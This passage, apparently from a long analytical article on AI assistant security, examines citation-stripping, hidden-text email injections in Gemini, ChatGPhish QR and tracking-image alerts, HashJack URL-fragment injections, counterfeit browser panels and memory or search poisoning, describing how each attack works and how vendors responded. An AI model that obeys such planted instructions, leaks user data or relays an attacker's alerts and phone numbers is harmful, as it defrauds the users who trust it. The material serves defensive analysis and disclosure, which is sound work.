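An answer can lack citations because the model visited no pages or because it visited pages and cited none. Of the 1,309 uncited GPT-4o answers, 1,242 had no logged page visit, so there was apparently nothing to cite, although Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's logs are incomplete. Only 817 of Gemini's 2,198 uncited answers had no logged visit. The other 1,381 cited none of the pages Gemini had visited, which looks the same to a reader as Eve's attack.

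A single source missing from a list is even harder to notice. The median Sonar answer drew on ten pages and cited five, and most of the uncited pages will be harmless. A reader who sees five references has no reason to suspect that the answer also used a sixth document.

### Should users reject uncited answers?

Telling users to reject any answer without a citation would not make those answers useful. RoyChowdhury and colleagues conclude that Copilot is "either useless or harmful" when it cites no source, because Bob can believe the answer and be misled, or reject it and have no answer.

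This is too pessimistic, because Bob can ask again, demand the sources or open the sales folder himself. The rule also makes Eve's attack harder, because she would have to either let Copilot cite her own report or forge a reference to someone else's file.

The harm the rule does depends on how often honest answers lack citations, because it applies to those answers too. Suppose again that 1% of answers are forged, which leaves 99 honest answers for each forgery, and that the attacker always removes the citation. The rates that Strauss and colleagues found then give the following results.

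| Models | Honest answers without a citation | Honest answers rejected for each forgery stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Sonar | 11% | about 10 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | about 25 |
| Gemini | 92% | about 91 |

Few people would keep to the rule at the Gemini rate. Rejecting ten honest answers to catch one forgery might be acceptable before closing a sales region or paying a supplier, when checking by hand is little trouble compared with a mistake. If forgeries are rarer than 1%, as they may well be, the number of honest answers rejected for each forgery caught rises in proportion.

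The rule also lets an attacker block a topic. If Eve's document strips the citation from every answer about jacket sales, Bob will reject them all if he follows the rule. RoyChowdhury and colleagues achieved a similar result by adding a claim that the report was confidential, which made Copilot refuse to answer the question even though Alice's genuine report was available. Either outcome would satisfy an employee who only wants to keep management from seeing the sales figures.

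Above all, the rule fails when an answer has a citation but leaves out the source that matters. The false error notice in Slack carried a working reference to the victim's own channel, so it would have passed. *CiteShade* (2026) develops this kind of attack for RAG systems and calls it citation laundering. In earlier work on planted documents, an attack succeeded if the search found the document and the model gave the attacker's answer. *CiteShade* also requires the wrong answer to come with a credible reference while the correct evidence is still among the retrieved documents. A user who insists on a citation would get one, but would need a list of everything the search fetched to see what the answer left out. The host application can take that list from its own retrieval records.

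## False security alerts in Gemini and ChatGPT summaries

A user who saw Slack AI's false error notice would have thought it came from Slack, the company, rather than a colleague. Applications have to send such notices, for instance when a login expires or someone signs in from a new device, and users get used to acting on them quickly. An assistant's answers appear in the same window as these notices, so an outsider who can add a sentence to an answer can try to pass that sentence off as a notice from the company.

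In July 2025, 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI, demonstrated a false Google warning in a Gemini summary. In May 2026, the security company Permiso demonstrated false account alerts in ChatGPT summaries. Both times, the model repeated text that a stranger had planted, and the renderer then made it look like part of the product. Repeating the planted text and styling it are separate problems that need different fixes.

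### A Google warning at the end of an email summary

Gemini for Workspace, the assistant in Google's office software, can summarize an email on request. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes an email with a visible message and a second passage hidden by using white text on a white background or a font size of zero. The recipient sees blank space in place of the second passage, but Gemini reads the email's underlying code, which contains both passages.

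The hidden passage contained an instruction to end the response with a particular warning, which Gemini repeated word for word. The user saw a normal summary, followed by a warning that their Gmail password was compromised and that they should call a phone number and quote a reference code. The attacker would answer the call and could then ask for the password. The email needs no link or attachment, so a spam filter detects only harmless text.

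The renderer only displayed the warning in Google's summary, and nothing marked the words as the sender's. A phone number works as plain text, so the attack would still have worked if Google had removed every link and image from Gemini's output.

Checking the source doesn't help much here, although in the Copilot case opening the cited file could have exposed the forged bank details. A suspicious Gmail user who opens the email will see no warning in it, and may well conclude that Google added the one in the summary.

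The attacker also wrapped the hidden passage in a tag that imitated a message from an administrator. Figueroa believes that Gemini's software gives text in such a tag a higher priority. But Ye and colleagues found that the way a text sounds can outweigh its official tag, so an imitation tag could work even without that priority, by making the passage sound like an order from someone in charge.

Figueroa proposes removing invisible text before the model reads it, and scanning summaries for phone numbers, web addresses and urgent language. Removing the text would have stopped this email, but the software has to recognize each of the many ways to hide text. The scan would flag a lot of harmless summaries, because work emails are full of phone numbers and deadlines. It might be better for the application to compare each phone number in the summary with the text the recipient can see, and withhold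 any number that appears only in the hidden part. An attacker could get around this by putting the number in a visible signature, but then the user would at least have a chance of noticing where it came from.

0DIN rated the risk as moderate because an attacker can send such emails in bulk but still needs the user to act. Researchers had reported similar attacks on Gemini in 2024, and Google had already published countermeasures when 0DIN disclosed this one on July 10, 2025.

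Google said it had seen no evidence of this specific method in real attacks, Kovacs reports in *Google Gemini Tricked Into Showing Phishing Message Hidden in Email*. Nobody is better placed to look, since Google runs both the mail service and the assistant, but it did not explain how it had looked, and its statement covers only this method. Google also pointed to its defences, including exercises that train its models to resist planted instructions. This training addresses how the model responds to such instructions. Google did not mention any change to how Gemini displays summaries, or say whether it had fixed this flaw.

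### Live links and images in ChatGPT

Permiso's *ChatGPhish* moved the attack from emails to web pages. The researchers added instructions to a project page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, then opened the page in the Firefox browser and had ChatGPT summarize it. The instructions were phrased as a formatting rule that every response must contain a normal summary followed by an account notice. ChatGPT produced a real summary of the project, then a notice about a new device on the user's account, with a link to an outside site.

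The real summary helps the attacker because a user who compares it with the page will find it accurate. The instruction is also hard to recognize as an attack, because users often ask models to follow templates and this one looks ordinary except for what it puts in the second part.

Permiso got the same result with a page on its own site, so the problem is not specific to GitHub. The company says Firefox is not at fault, because the browser only passes the page's content to ChatGPT. According to The Hacker News, Permiso had used an email to influence a Copilot summary in a similar way two months earlier.

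ChatGPT's renderer contributed much more than Gemini's did. The model wrote only text, and the renderer turned some of it into live links and images.

| On the screen | What the model wrote | What the renderer did |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's password warning | The attacker's sentences and phone number | Displayed them as part of the summary |
| ChatGPT's account alert | A heading and a notice about a new device | Formatted them like the real summary above |
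| Link | A few words and a web address | Made the words clickable, with no origin label |
| QR code | The address of an image | Fetched the image from the attacker's storage and displayed it |
| Tracking image | The address of an image | Fetched it, which notified the attacker's server |

Andi Ahmeti, the Permiso researcher behind the work, argues in TechNadu's *When Third-Party Content Appears Inside ChatGPT Responses, Trust Gets Transferred Unintentionally* that this was "not fundamentally a model problem". Ahmeti expects some planted instructions to get past any model's defences, and wants the renderer to treat material from a summarized page differently from the assistant's own text.

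This is convincing for the links and images. If ChatGPT had blocked images from unknown sites, no QR code or tracking image would have appeared, however completely the page had misled the model. It is less so for the two written alerts. Software can check whether a web address in the answer also occurs in the page, but it can't easily tell which words in a fluent paragraph the model took from a stranger, so the model's resistance to being misled still matters a great deal for those alerts.

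The tracking image is the only part of ChatGPhish that works without a mistake by the user. Each time ChatGPT displays the answer, the attacker's server receives the user's IP address, browser type and the exact time. A website's owner gets the same details whenever somebody opens a page on it, so if the victim is reading the attacker's own site, the attacker learns only that they also asked ChatGPT for a summary, and when. The image reveals more on GitHub, because the attacker can write a page there but can't read the server's logs. Permiso suggests that an attacker could use the image to confirm that a chosen target had read a page, and then prepare a second attack.

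### From the computer to the phone

A QR code is a picture that encodes text, in this case a web address. Permiso put one in ChatGPT's answer next to the account alert, where an ordinary link could also have gone. The code is useful to an attacker because most protections on a computer need an address to inspect.

When a user points at a link, the browser shows where it leads. Browsers also compare addresses with lists of dangerous sites, and a company's security software may rewrite or block links. A password manager, which stores passwords together with the sites they belong to, won't fill in an OpenAI password on a site that only looks like OpenAI's. A QR code bypasses all these checks because the computer only displays an image, and the user's phone decodes the address and opens it.

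The phone may also belong to the employee, and the employer's filters probably don't cover it then. But Permiso overstates how exposed the phone is. Many camera apps show the site's name before opening it, phone browsers have their own lists of dangerous sites, and a password manager on the phone applies the same test as one on the computer. Scanning a code also takes more effort than clicking, although the account alert makes scanning seem normal because people already scan codes to sign in to some services.

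Ordinary phishing, in which criminals imitate a trusted sender to obtain passwords or money, uses QR codes for the same reason. In its 2026 report on email threats, the email security company Barracuda lists documents with embedded QR codes among the delivery methods that get past traditional defences. Ahmeti advises treating a QR code as an encoded web address rather than a harmless image. An application that followed this advice would decode each QR code before displaying it and check the address as it checks links.

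### OpenAI's handling of the report

Permiso sent its first report to OpenAI on April 29, 2026, through Bugcrowd, a service that manages vulnerability reports for companies. The title mentioned cross-site scripting, an attack that runs the attacker's code inside someone else's web page. A day later, OpenAI marked the report "Not Reproducible" because it lacked detail. Permiso submitted a fuller version on May 1, with screenshots and a title that no longer mentioned scripting. OpenAI classed it as "Not Applicable" and later as a duplicate of an earlier report. Permiso asked for further discussion on May 7 and published its findings on May 29.

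eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) concluded from the timeline that OpenAI had apparently not fixed the problem, but knew about it because it had answered the first report. The duplicate label is better evidence of that, since it means somebody else had told OpenAI before Permiso did. It does not reveal whether OpenAI thought the problem serious or had started on a fix.

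The risk from images in ChatGPT had been public since at least April 2023, when Willison's *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* described an attack by Roman Samoilenko that was more harmful than Permiso's. A website altered the text that visitors copied from it, so that they pasted hidden instructions into ChatGPT along with the passage they wanted. The instructions made the model write an image address that contained data from the chat, and loading the single-pixel image sent the data to the attacker. Permiso's images leaked details of the user's connection but not the conversation.

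In June 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT, a stricter setting for confidential data that blocks images from the internet and limits network requests (Antipov, 2026, *У ChatGPT нашли выход из режима изоляции*). If the mode works as described, it should stop ChatGPhish's QR codes and tracking images for anyone who uses it, but written alerts would still get through.

The security company Check Point then found a way around Lockdown Mode. ChatGPT can display a small web page inside an answer, in a frame that is supposed to restrict what the page's code can do. Check Point's code opened a new window outside the frame, which could send a chat to an attacker or show a fake ChatGPT update that offered malware for download. In the desktop app, the fake update window had ChatGPT's own icon, so it looked more like a system notice than a paragraph at the end of a summary does. OpenAI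 told Check Point on September 18 that it had removed the permissions involved. Check Point published its account on November 5 and reported no real attacks.

A third flaw involved the same preview feature. Goyal (2026), in *Do the Math*, describes a shared ChatGPT conversation that ran an attacker's code in the account of anyone who opened the link. OpenAI graded this report P1 and fixed the flaw on October 26.

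OpenAI acted quickly on these two flaws, in contrast to the labels it gave Permiso, possibly because Check Point's and Goyal's code escaped from a frame meant to contain it, and engineers could find the gap and close it. In ChatGPhish, nothing escaped, and the renderer displayed a link because the model had written one, as it does in thousands of legitimate answers. OpenAI hasn't said that this was its reason, and it is unclear whether Permiso's pages still work on current models.

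### What criminals have used

Emails with instructions for AI assistants were already circulating when 0DIN published. Less than three weeks later, on July 30, Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) reported that the company's analysts had found attacks that placed malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails.

Barracuda described newer examples in October 2026. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the senders were trying to manipulate people and assistants with the same message. One email offered the human reader a password-protected attachment and gave the password in the text. Hidden instructions in the same email were meant to influence how an assistant summarized or handled it. Arntz (2026) reported in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* that another email told a summarizing assistant to add a false priority action,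 which was to change a supplier's payment details.

The second email is meant for the same kind of theft as the bank-details attack on Copilot, but it uses the method of the Gemini warning. The user would read its text as the assistant's own recommendation, in a list of things to do that day, so the text does not need to look like a notice from Google.

Both examples show what attackers sent, but not what happened next. Hidden text reaches the model only if the mail tool passes it on, and Arntz points out that this varies by tool.

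Criminals have also used ChatGPT's appearance to deceive people without planting instructions for a model to follow. OpenAI lets users build and publish their own versions of ChatGPT, called custom GPTs. *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the security company Huntress found one that attackers had named "Plus 5.6", as if it were a new OpenAI model. Its page on the real ChatGPT website sent visitors to a false security check elsewhere. The false check persuaded them to run a Windows command that could install malware with access to their files, screen, webcam and microphone.

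### Is this just phishing?

A sceptic can argue that both demonstrations are ordinary phishing with an extra step. According to Gridinsoft's *ChatGPhish AI Summary Phish*, the danger starts when a user clicks, scans, signs in or downloads something, as it does with a phishing email. Criminals can also imitate OpenAI more easily by email, which would work on people who have never asked ChatGPT to summarize anything. Poireault's *ChatGPT Among Top 10 Most Impersonated Brands in Phishing Attacks* (2026) reports that ChatGPT entered the top ten for the first time in 2026. Pogorelec's *A fake ChatGPT billing email is after your OpenAI password* (2026) describes one such email, which contained a false bill for $23.80 and a link that led through Google to a copy of OpenAI's login page.

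A false alert in a summary reaches fewer people than an ordinary phishing email, because the recipient has to ask for a summary and the model has to follow the attacker's instructions. Suppose an attacker sends 10,000 ordinary phishing emails and 1% of the recipients fall for them, which makes 100 victims. If the attacker relies on summaries instead, 5% of the recipients ask for one, and the model follows the instructions half the time, only 250 people see the false alert. It would have to fool 40% of them to produce the same 100 victims, and more than 40% before an attacker preferred it to an email. These rates are invented, and neither 0DIN nor Permiso published a success rate that could replace them.

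An attacker can target both the reader and the assistant with one email. The email with the locked attachment had a lure for the reader and instructions for the assistant, and adding the instructions took almost no effort. The instructions may also reach people who don't fall for the lure. Arntz describes a user who ignores a suspicious email and later asks an assistant to summarize the inbox. The same request then appears in the summary as a recommendation.

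Expert Insights' *ChatGPT Can Be Tricked Into Delivering Phishing Links From Any Web Page* (2026) reports that Ahmeti sees ChatGPhish as a problem of trust transfer, in which users trust a stranger's text as they would the assistant's because they can't see that a stranger wrote it. Apollo Raines, a software developer whom Arntz quotes, says that email users "haven't learned to distrust their AI assistant".

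This is plausible, but neither 0DIN nor Permiso tested it on users, and some people may find a sudden password warning beneath a newsletter summary very odd. A firmer part of the argument, which doesn't depend on how users react, is that a summary removes the sender's address, any warning from the mail program, and the clumsy formatting that phishing emails often have. It also displays the attacker's text inside Google's or OpenAI's own interface, which the attacker could only have imitated in an email.

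That frame is worthless as a sign of who wrote the words inside it, because honest text and planted text always carry it alike.

To protect users from false alerts, Figueroa recommends teaching them that Gemini's summaries are informational, not authoritative security alerts. A company could go further and promise never to send an account alert through a summary. Users could then ignore every alert in a summary and, if worried, open their account page themselves. Unlike with a rule against uncited answers, users would miss almost nothing useful, because the only genuine alerts they would ignore are those in summaries of real warning emails, and the account page would show the same information.

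The rule would not stop the email about the supplier's payment details. People ask for a summary of their inbox to find out what they need to do, so a good summary should include a request to update a supplier's account.

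## False answers shown beside a genuine web address

Several browsers now have an assistant in a panel beside the page, so a user can ask about a bank's website while the page and its address stay in view. In November 2025, the security company Cato Networks showed that an attacker can use a genuine address to deliver a false answer. The browser displayed the right page under the right name, while the assistant gave out an attacker's phone number or login link. The attack worked even though a stranger can't change the site's name in the address bar, which should make deception harder than in an email summary.

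### Instructions after the "#"

A web address can end with a "#" followed by text called a fragment. Websites mostly use fragments to take a reader straight to one heading on a long page. The browser never sends the fragment to the site's server, so anyone can add text after a "#" in a bank's address and the link will normally still open the bank's ordinary page.

Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, calls the attack HashJack. The attacker writes instructions for a model in the fragment of a real site's address and sends out the link. The victim opens it, sees the real site and asks the assistant a question. The browser then gives the model the full address along with the page, and the model may follow the instructions.

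Earlier attackers needed somewhere to write their instructions, such as the victim's mailbox, a public Slack channel or a project page on GitHub. HashJack also works on a site that publishes nothing by outsiders, and Simonovich describes it as the first known indirect prompt injection that can use any legitimate website. It leaves little evidence on the site because the server's log contains only the address without the fragment. The fragment also never reaches network filters, and the page's own protections aren't triggered because nobody has altered the page.

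The fragment appears in the address bar, but a long address runs past the end of the bar, and Help Net Security's *New “HashJack” attack can hijack AI browsers and assistants* notes that attackers can disguise the text. A user who checks only the site's name will see the correct one. Opening the site from a bookmark before asking the assistant anything is a better precaution, because the bookmarked address doesn't contain the attacker's text.

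### Results on Comet, Copilot and Gemini

Simonovich tried six scenarios on mid-2025 versions of Perplexity's browser Comet, Microsoft's Copilot in Edge and Google's Gemini in Chrome, using demonstration websites.

| Scenario | Comet | Copilot in Edge | Gemini in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| False support number or chat link | Worked | Worked, but Edge asked before opening links | Text worked, links often led to a Google search |
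| User's data sent to the attacker | Worked | Not observed | Not observed |
| Invented market news | Worked | Worked | Worked |
| Instructions for installing malware or weakening a device's security | Worked, with direct links | Worked, but Edge asked before opening links | Text worked, links often led to a Google search |
| Altered dose of a medicine | Worked | Worked | Worked |
| False login link | Worked | Worked, but Edge asked before opening the link | Link often led to a Google search |

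Comet did worst because it can act on its own, such as by filling in forms and opening addresses. When a user on a bank's page asked about a loan, Comet sent details of the user or the page to the attacker's server in the background, without the user clicking anything. Copilot and Gemini only displayed text and links. *‘HashJack’ demo hides malicious instructions in URL* (Hurley, 2025) reports that asking Copilot about new services produced a false request to verify the user's account.

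The protections in Edge and Chrome applied to links, but users who open a false link can also see the false site's name in the address bar. The protections did not cover phone numbers, which have no address to check. In the medicine scenario, the user could have compared the answer with the genuine page beside it, but the assistant presented the false dose as an update, which would give the user a reason to dismiss the difference.

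Simonovich gives no success rates, and his estimates of the danger seem to conflict. He wrote in his report that the attack is far more likely to succeed than traditional phishing, but he told Help Net Security that widespread exploitation was unlikely because the victim has to use the assistant as well as open the link. Both could be true if few recipients ask the assistant a question but those who do are easy to fool. Cato, which sells network security products, did not test this on users.

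HashJack failed on two other products, OpenAI's browser Atlas and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. Simonovich told Help Net Security that Claude for Chrome has no direct access to the fragment. He did not explain why the attack failed on Atlas.

### Two fixes and a refusal

Cato reported the flaw on July 30, 2025. When it couldn't reach Perplexity, it turned to Bugcrowd, which also handled Permiso's report to OpenAI. Bugcrowd closed the case as "Not Applicable" because it could not identify a security impact. Cato sent more scenarios, and on October 10, Perplexity admitted that it had mishandled the case and rated the flaw critical. It applied its final fix on November 18. A "Not Applicable" label is therefore weak evidence that a report was wrong.

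Microsoft confirmed the issue in September and reported a fix on October 27. It told Cato that it had also looked for variants and addressed them. Neither company said whether its assistant now ignores fragments or filters them for suspicious instructions.

An engineer on Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, reproduced the behaviour in Chrome within two days of Cato's report. Google accepted as a low-severity bug that Gemini sometimes failed to redirect a link through Google search, but it did not treat HashJack itself as a vulnerability. Cato filed a second report with the team that handles abuse of Google's products, which marked it "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" on October 3. According to Simonovich, Google called the effect social engineering, meaning that the attacker tricks a person instead of breaking through a technical barrier.

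### Google's reasoning

Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* explains that AI features use web addresses and page content to produce answers, so both are expected to affect the output. The behavior is "intended" in that sense, not because Google wants Gemini to give out scammers' phone numbers. Controlling the output is not a security issue "unless some further harm to a user can be demonstrated". Planted text that makes an assistant take a harmful action or leak information may qualify as a security issue.

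A good argument for this line is that a security boundary has to be enforceable, and nobody can yet guarantee that a model will ignore every planted instruction. If each misleading answer counted as a vulnerability, researchers could file a new report for every new wording. Chromium makes a similar point about hidden text on web pages, which Chrome may try to remove but can't always catch. Google left prompt injections out of the bounty programme it opened for its AI products in October 2025 but still encouraged people to report them, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

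A fix that covers only fragments would also be narrow, because an attacker might move the instructions into the address's parameters, which follow a "?". Many sites ignore parameters they don't recognize. The server would then receive the instructions, so the site's owner could find them in the log, but the victim would see the same false answer.

Chromium's reasoning is weaker where it compares the assistant with an ordinary web page. Chromium argues in its FAQ that pages can already contain links and redirect visitors, so a link that reaches the user through an AI feature gives attackers no new opening. But a bank's page normally displays a false phone number only if somebody with access to the page puts it there. HashJack gives attackers a new ability, because it lets a person without that access place a number next to the bank's page and name. Withholding the fragment from the assistant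 would remove this ability with little loss, since the assistant can usually answer questions about a page without it.

HashJack also comes close to something that Chromium does treat as a security bug. Under the FAQ, a misleading display counts as one if it would lead a reasonably careful user to make a wrong security decision, but not if it merely gets someone to open an unexpected link. For the false login link, Google could reply that the address bar will reveal the false site before the user types a password. That argument fails for a false phone number, because even a careful user who calls it has no further chance to check an address.

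### Has Google changed its position?

Google has put its position in writing and appears to have kept to it. Windows Report's *Google Quietly Sets New AI Security Rules in Chrome* found that Chromium's FAQ had no section on AI in late August, around the time of Cato's first report. Google has since added one, and its entry on paths, parameters and fragments is worded identically in two versions of the FAQ that differ elsewhere. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) reports that Google also dismissed another flaw as social engineering in October 2025, when a researcher showed that invisible characters in emails and calendar invitations could carry instructions to Gemini.

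Chrome has changed how it limits an assistant's actions. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model that checks each action Gemini proposes against the user's request. This model receives only a description of the action, not the page's text, so a page cannot mislead it directly. Chrome also restricts which sites the assistant may use for a task and asks the user before a purchase or sign-in. Google offers up to $20,000 for reports of serious breaches of these protections.

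Such measures are aimed at attacks like the one on Comet, in which the assistant itself sent data to the attacker. Showing a false phone number involves no such action, so the second model has nothing to veto. It is unclear whether the 2025 links still mislead Gemini, because Cato tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Google has replaced that model several times since.

### Counterfeit assistant panels

On October 23, 2025, a month before Cato's report, SiliconANGLE (2025) covered an attack that produces similar false answers without misleading the browser's assistant. SquareX's *AI Sidebar Spoofing* describes a malicious browser extension that draws its own copy of the assistant's panel. (An extension is a small program that a user adds to the browser, such as an ad blocker.) SquareX, which sells browser security software, demonstrated the attack on Comet and found that it was also possible on Atlas,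 Edge, Brave and Firefox.

The victim first has to install the extension, either a new one posing as a useful tool or a legitimate one the attacker has taken over. The extension needs permission to change the pages the victim visits and to store data. CPO Magazine's *AI Sidebar Spoofing Attack* notes that popular extensions such as Grammarly need similar permissions, so the request looks normal. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Sidebar Spoofing Puts ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and Other Browsers at Risk*, the extension adds code to the page when the victim opens a new tab, and this code draws the panel.

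Kaspersky's *AI sidebar spoofing* reports that SquareX connected the false panel to Google's Gemini model and altered its answers only on topics chosen in advance. Someone who tests the extension with a few ordinary questions will therefore find nothing wrong.

SquareX's examples differ in how much the address bar could have helped:

- **A cryptocurrency exchange.** The user asks how to sell currency on Binance and gets a link to a copy of its login page. The address contains "binacee", so a careful reader could spot it.
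- **A file-sharing site.** The panel recommends a site that asks the user to sign in with Google. The login page is Google's own and has a genuine address, but it then asks the user to give the attacker's site full access to their email and files.
- **A program for the Mac.** The installation guide is correct except for the last command, which gives the attacker remote control of the computer. The user pastes it into a window outside the browser, where there is no address bar.

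The counterfeit panel helps the attacker less in the first example than in the others, because an extension that can change every page could already read a password as the user types it on the real Binance site. The extension can't normally run commands on the computer, so it needs the user to run them. Access granted through Google can also continue after the user removes the extension.

### Who can fix which attack

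| | HashJack | Counterfeit panel |
|---|---|---|
| What the victim must do first | Open a link and ask a question | Install an extension and ask a question |
| Page and address | Genuine | Genuine |
| Panel | Genuine | Drawn by the attacker |
| Model | The browser's own, following planted instructions | Any model the attacker connects |
| Who can stop it | The assistant's developer | The extension store, the browser's developer or an employer |

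If Perplexity trained Comet's assistant to resist every planted instruction, that would stop HashJack but not the counterfeit panel, because questions entered in the panel never reach the assistant. SquareX reported its findings to Perplexity and OpenAI, but SecurityWeek considers such attacks hard to prevent fully when they depend so much on what the victim does. The browser's developer may not accept responsibility either. Chromium's *Extensions Security FAQ* does not count an extension that breaks the store's rules as a browser bug, and directs users to report it to the store.

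Google does act when an extension gets into the genuine panel. Security MEA's *Vulnerability in Chrome Allowed Extensions to Hijack New Gemini Panel* describes a high-severity flaw, found by the security company Palo Alto Networks, that could have let an extension with basic permissions use Gemini's panel to reach the camera, the microphone and local files. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, September 2026) reports another attack by extensions on the real assistants in Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. Google and Microsoft had already fixed it in their browsers, according to 窓の杜's *たった1つの拡張機能で5つのWebブラウザーのAIを乗っ取れちゃう!?* (2026). Like SquareX's attack, these start with an extension, but the browser's developer can stop them with a fix because they pass through a component it controls.

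An employer can guard against counterfeit panels by allowing only approved extensions. This would not stop a website from drawing a false panel on its own pages, which SquareX also considers possible, but that panel would disappear as soon as the user left the site.

A browser could also make its own panel harder to copy. Chromium's FAQ explains that a web page can draw only inside the large rectangle below the toolbar. Chrome shows trustworthy information, such as connection details, in a bubble that overlaps the toolbar, where no page can draw. An assistant's panel could overlap the toolbar too, and code that an extension adds to a page could not reproduce the overlap. Users would still have to notice when the overlap was missing, as they must with a missing padlock.

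## Genuine citations to planted pages

HashJack and the counterfeit panel both put a false answer beside a page that didn't contain it, so a user who read the page could notice the difference. An attacker can remove that difference by publishing the false claim and waiting for an assistant to find it. The citation is then accurate, and opening it seems to confirm the answer. MITRE lists this variant as a correct citation to attacker-supplied data. The attack requires no hidden instructions or knowledge of citation markers.

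### An invented world champion

In April 2026, Ron Stoner described on his blog how he had invented the title of world champion of 6 Nimmt!, a German card game, and given it to himself. He chose a little-known game because a question about its champion would bring up only about ten useful pages, and he knew of no real championship that could contradict his claim.

He registered the domain 6nimmt.com for about $12 and posted a press release there, written by a language model, about his victory in Munich in January 2025. Then he added a paragraph about the championship to Wikipedia's article on the game, citing only his own site. This took about twenty minutes.

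Stoner had written both the press release and the Wikipedia paragraph that repeated it, so anyone who now looked up the champion found two sources that agreed. Many people trust Wikipedia, and the paragraph's footnote led to what looked like an organizer's announcement. In *I won a championship that doesn't exist*, a Hacker News thread that the user SEJeff started about the post, one reader complained that an assistant had even cited Wikipedia more than once for the same claim.

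Stoner reports that several leading models repeated the title. He shows their answers in screenshots, but his text doesn't name the assistants or say when he asked them. The Wikipedia paragraph stayed up from early 2025 until he published his account, when somebody removed it within minutes. Assistants could therefore have found it for more than a year, but it is unclear how long they repeated it. One reader who asked Claude Opus 4.7 after the post appeared got Stoner's account and a warning about a possible hoax. Another pointed out that the game's publisher seems to have run a real championship since 2018, in which case the planted claim displaced a true answer.

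Stoner also warns that models trained on a copy of Wikipedia from that period may keep naming him without searching. He did not test this. He had planted two documents, whereas the research he cites needed about 250 to compromise a model.

A false claim can also spread without Wikipedia. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who spent twenty minutes writing an article on his personal website, ranking himself first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Less than a day later, Google's Gemini app, the AI answers at the top of Google Search and ChatGPT repeated the ranking, but Claude did not. The journalist worked for the BBC, according to *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026), an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents.

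Willison had done something similar in 2024, when he named a whale "Teresa T" in a blog post and a video caption, and assistants repeated the name for weeks. He told this story in the Hacker News discussion and said his well-read blog had probably helped. About five hours later, another user found that Google's answer about the whale had mixed in the discussion's title and now described the naming as a way to create a championship that doesn't exist.

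### Links that change what an assistant remembers

Stoner needed his pages to come up in a search. A company can also try to influence which pages an assistant prefers through the memory feature of assistants such as Copilot and ChatGPT, which saves facts and preferences from one conversation for use in later ones. Microsoft called this method "AI Recommendation Poisoning" in February 2026.

A website shows a button that offers an AI summary of the page. The button links to the user's own assistant, and the text after the "?" in the link's address fills in a prompt. The prompt asks for the summary, then asks the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, in some cases specifically for citations. Unlike a HashJack fragment, the prompt appears in the assistant's input field, but a user who only wants a summary has little reason to read it to the end.

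Over 60 days, Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found about 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All 31 companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools generate the links, and their makers advertise the tools as a way to get cited more often.

Microsoft counted attempts and did not report how many people clicked, how often an assistant saved the instruction, or whether any later answer favoured a company because of it. The effect varied between assistants and changed over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported. Microsoft's example of a finance chief who buys the wrong cloud service because of a poisoned recommendation is fictional.

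If such an instruction works, the source list will look normal. The assistant may cite a real page on the company's site and summarize it correctly, but the list won't show that a saved instruction caused it to pick that page over a competitor's. Microsoft advises users to ask the assistant why it recommends something and to request references. This is a weak test, because the company's own pages are genuine references, and Wallat and colleagues showed that a model can cite a page that didn't influence its choice. A better check is to open the assistant's settings, where most products let users read and delete saved memories.

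Microsoft also points out that many of the sites have comment sections or forums. An assistant that treats the whole site as trustworthy might give a stranger's comment the same weight as the site's own content, which would help an attacker who has no connection with the company.

### How good are the sources that assistants cite?

Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, measured how often assistants cite unreliable sites, without planting any pages for the test. They took 100 claims that fact-checkers had examined, 20 each on health, climate change, the war in Ukraine, US politics and local affairs. They put each claim to four assistants in six wordings, half from a simulated fact-checker testing the claim and half from a simulated believer seeking to confirm it. They then looked up each cited site in a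 public database of media ratings, adding their own categories for sites such as government pages.

| Assistant | Sources per conversation | Credible | Not credible | Conversations citing a disinformation site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 6 | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 8 | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% |

A low rate of unreliable sources can still affect many users. About one in fifty of GPT-5's rated sources was unreliable, but it cited so many sources that 15% of its conversations included a disinformation site. On the war in Ukraine, the four assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources, roughly three quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets. Qwen Chat seldom cited an unreliable source, but when it did, about 60% of the factual statements in the answer rested on such sources.

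The user's attitude made little difference. Unreliable sources made up 1.8% of GPT-4o's sources for the fact-checker and 2.7% for the believer, and the margins of error overlap.

These assistants date from 2025, and newer ones may choose more reliable sources. In the 58 conversations where GPT-5 switched to a slower reasoning mode, 0.4% of its sources were unreliable, compared with 2.2% in the others. But GPT-5 chose when to switch, so the questions in those conversations may also have been different.

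A bigger limitation for planted pages is that Vykopal and colleagues left unrated sites out of these percentages. A newly registered site has no rating, so 6nimmt.com would not have counted as unreliable. Rating whole sites also can't detect one false paragraph on a good site. For example, *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (January 2026) reports that over 75% of ChatGPT's health sources were established institutions, and it counts Wikipedia as one.

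### Planting pages on purpose

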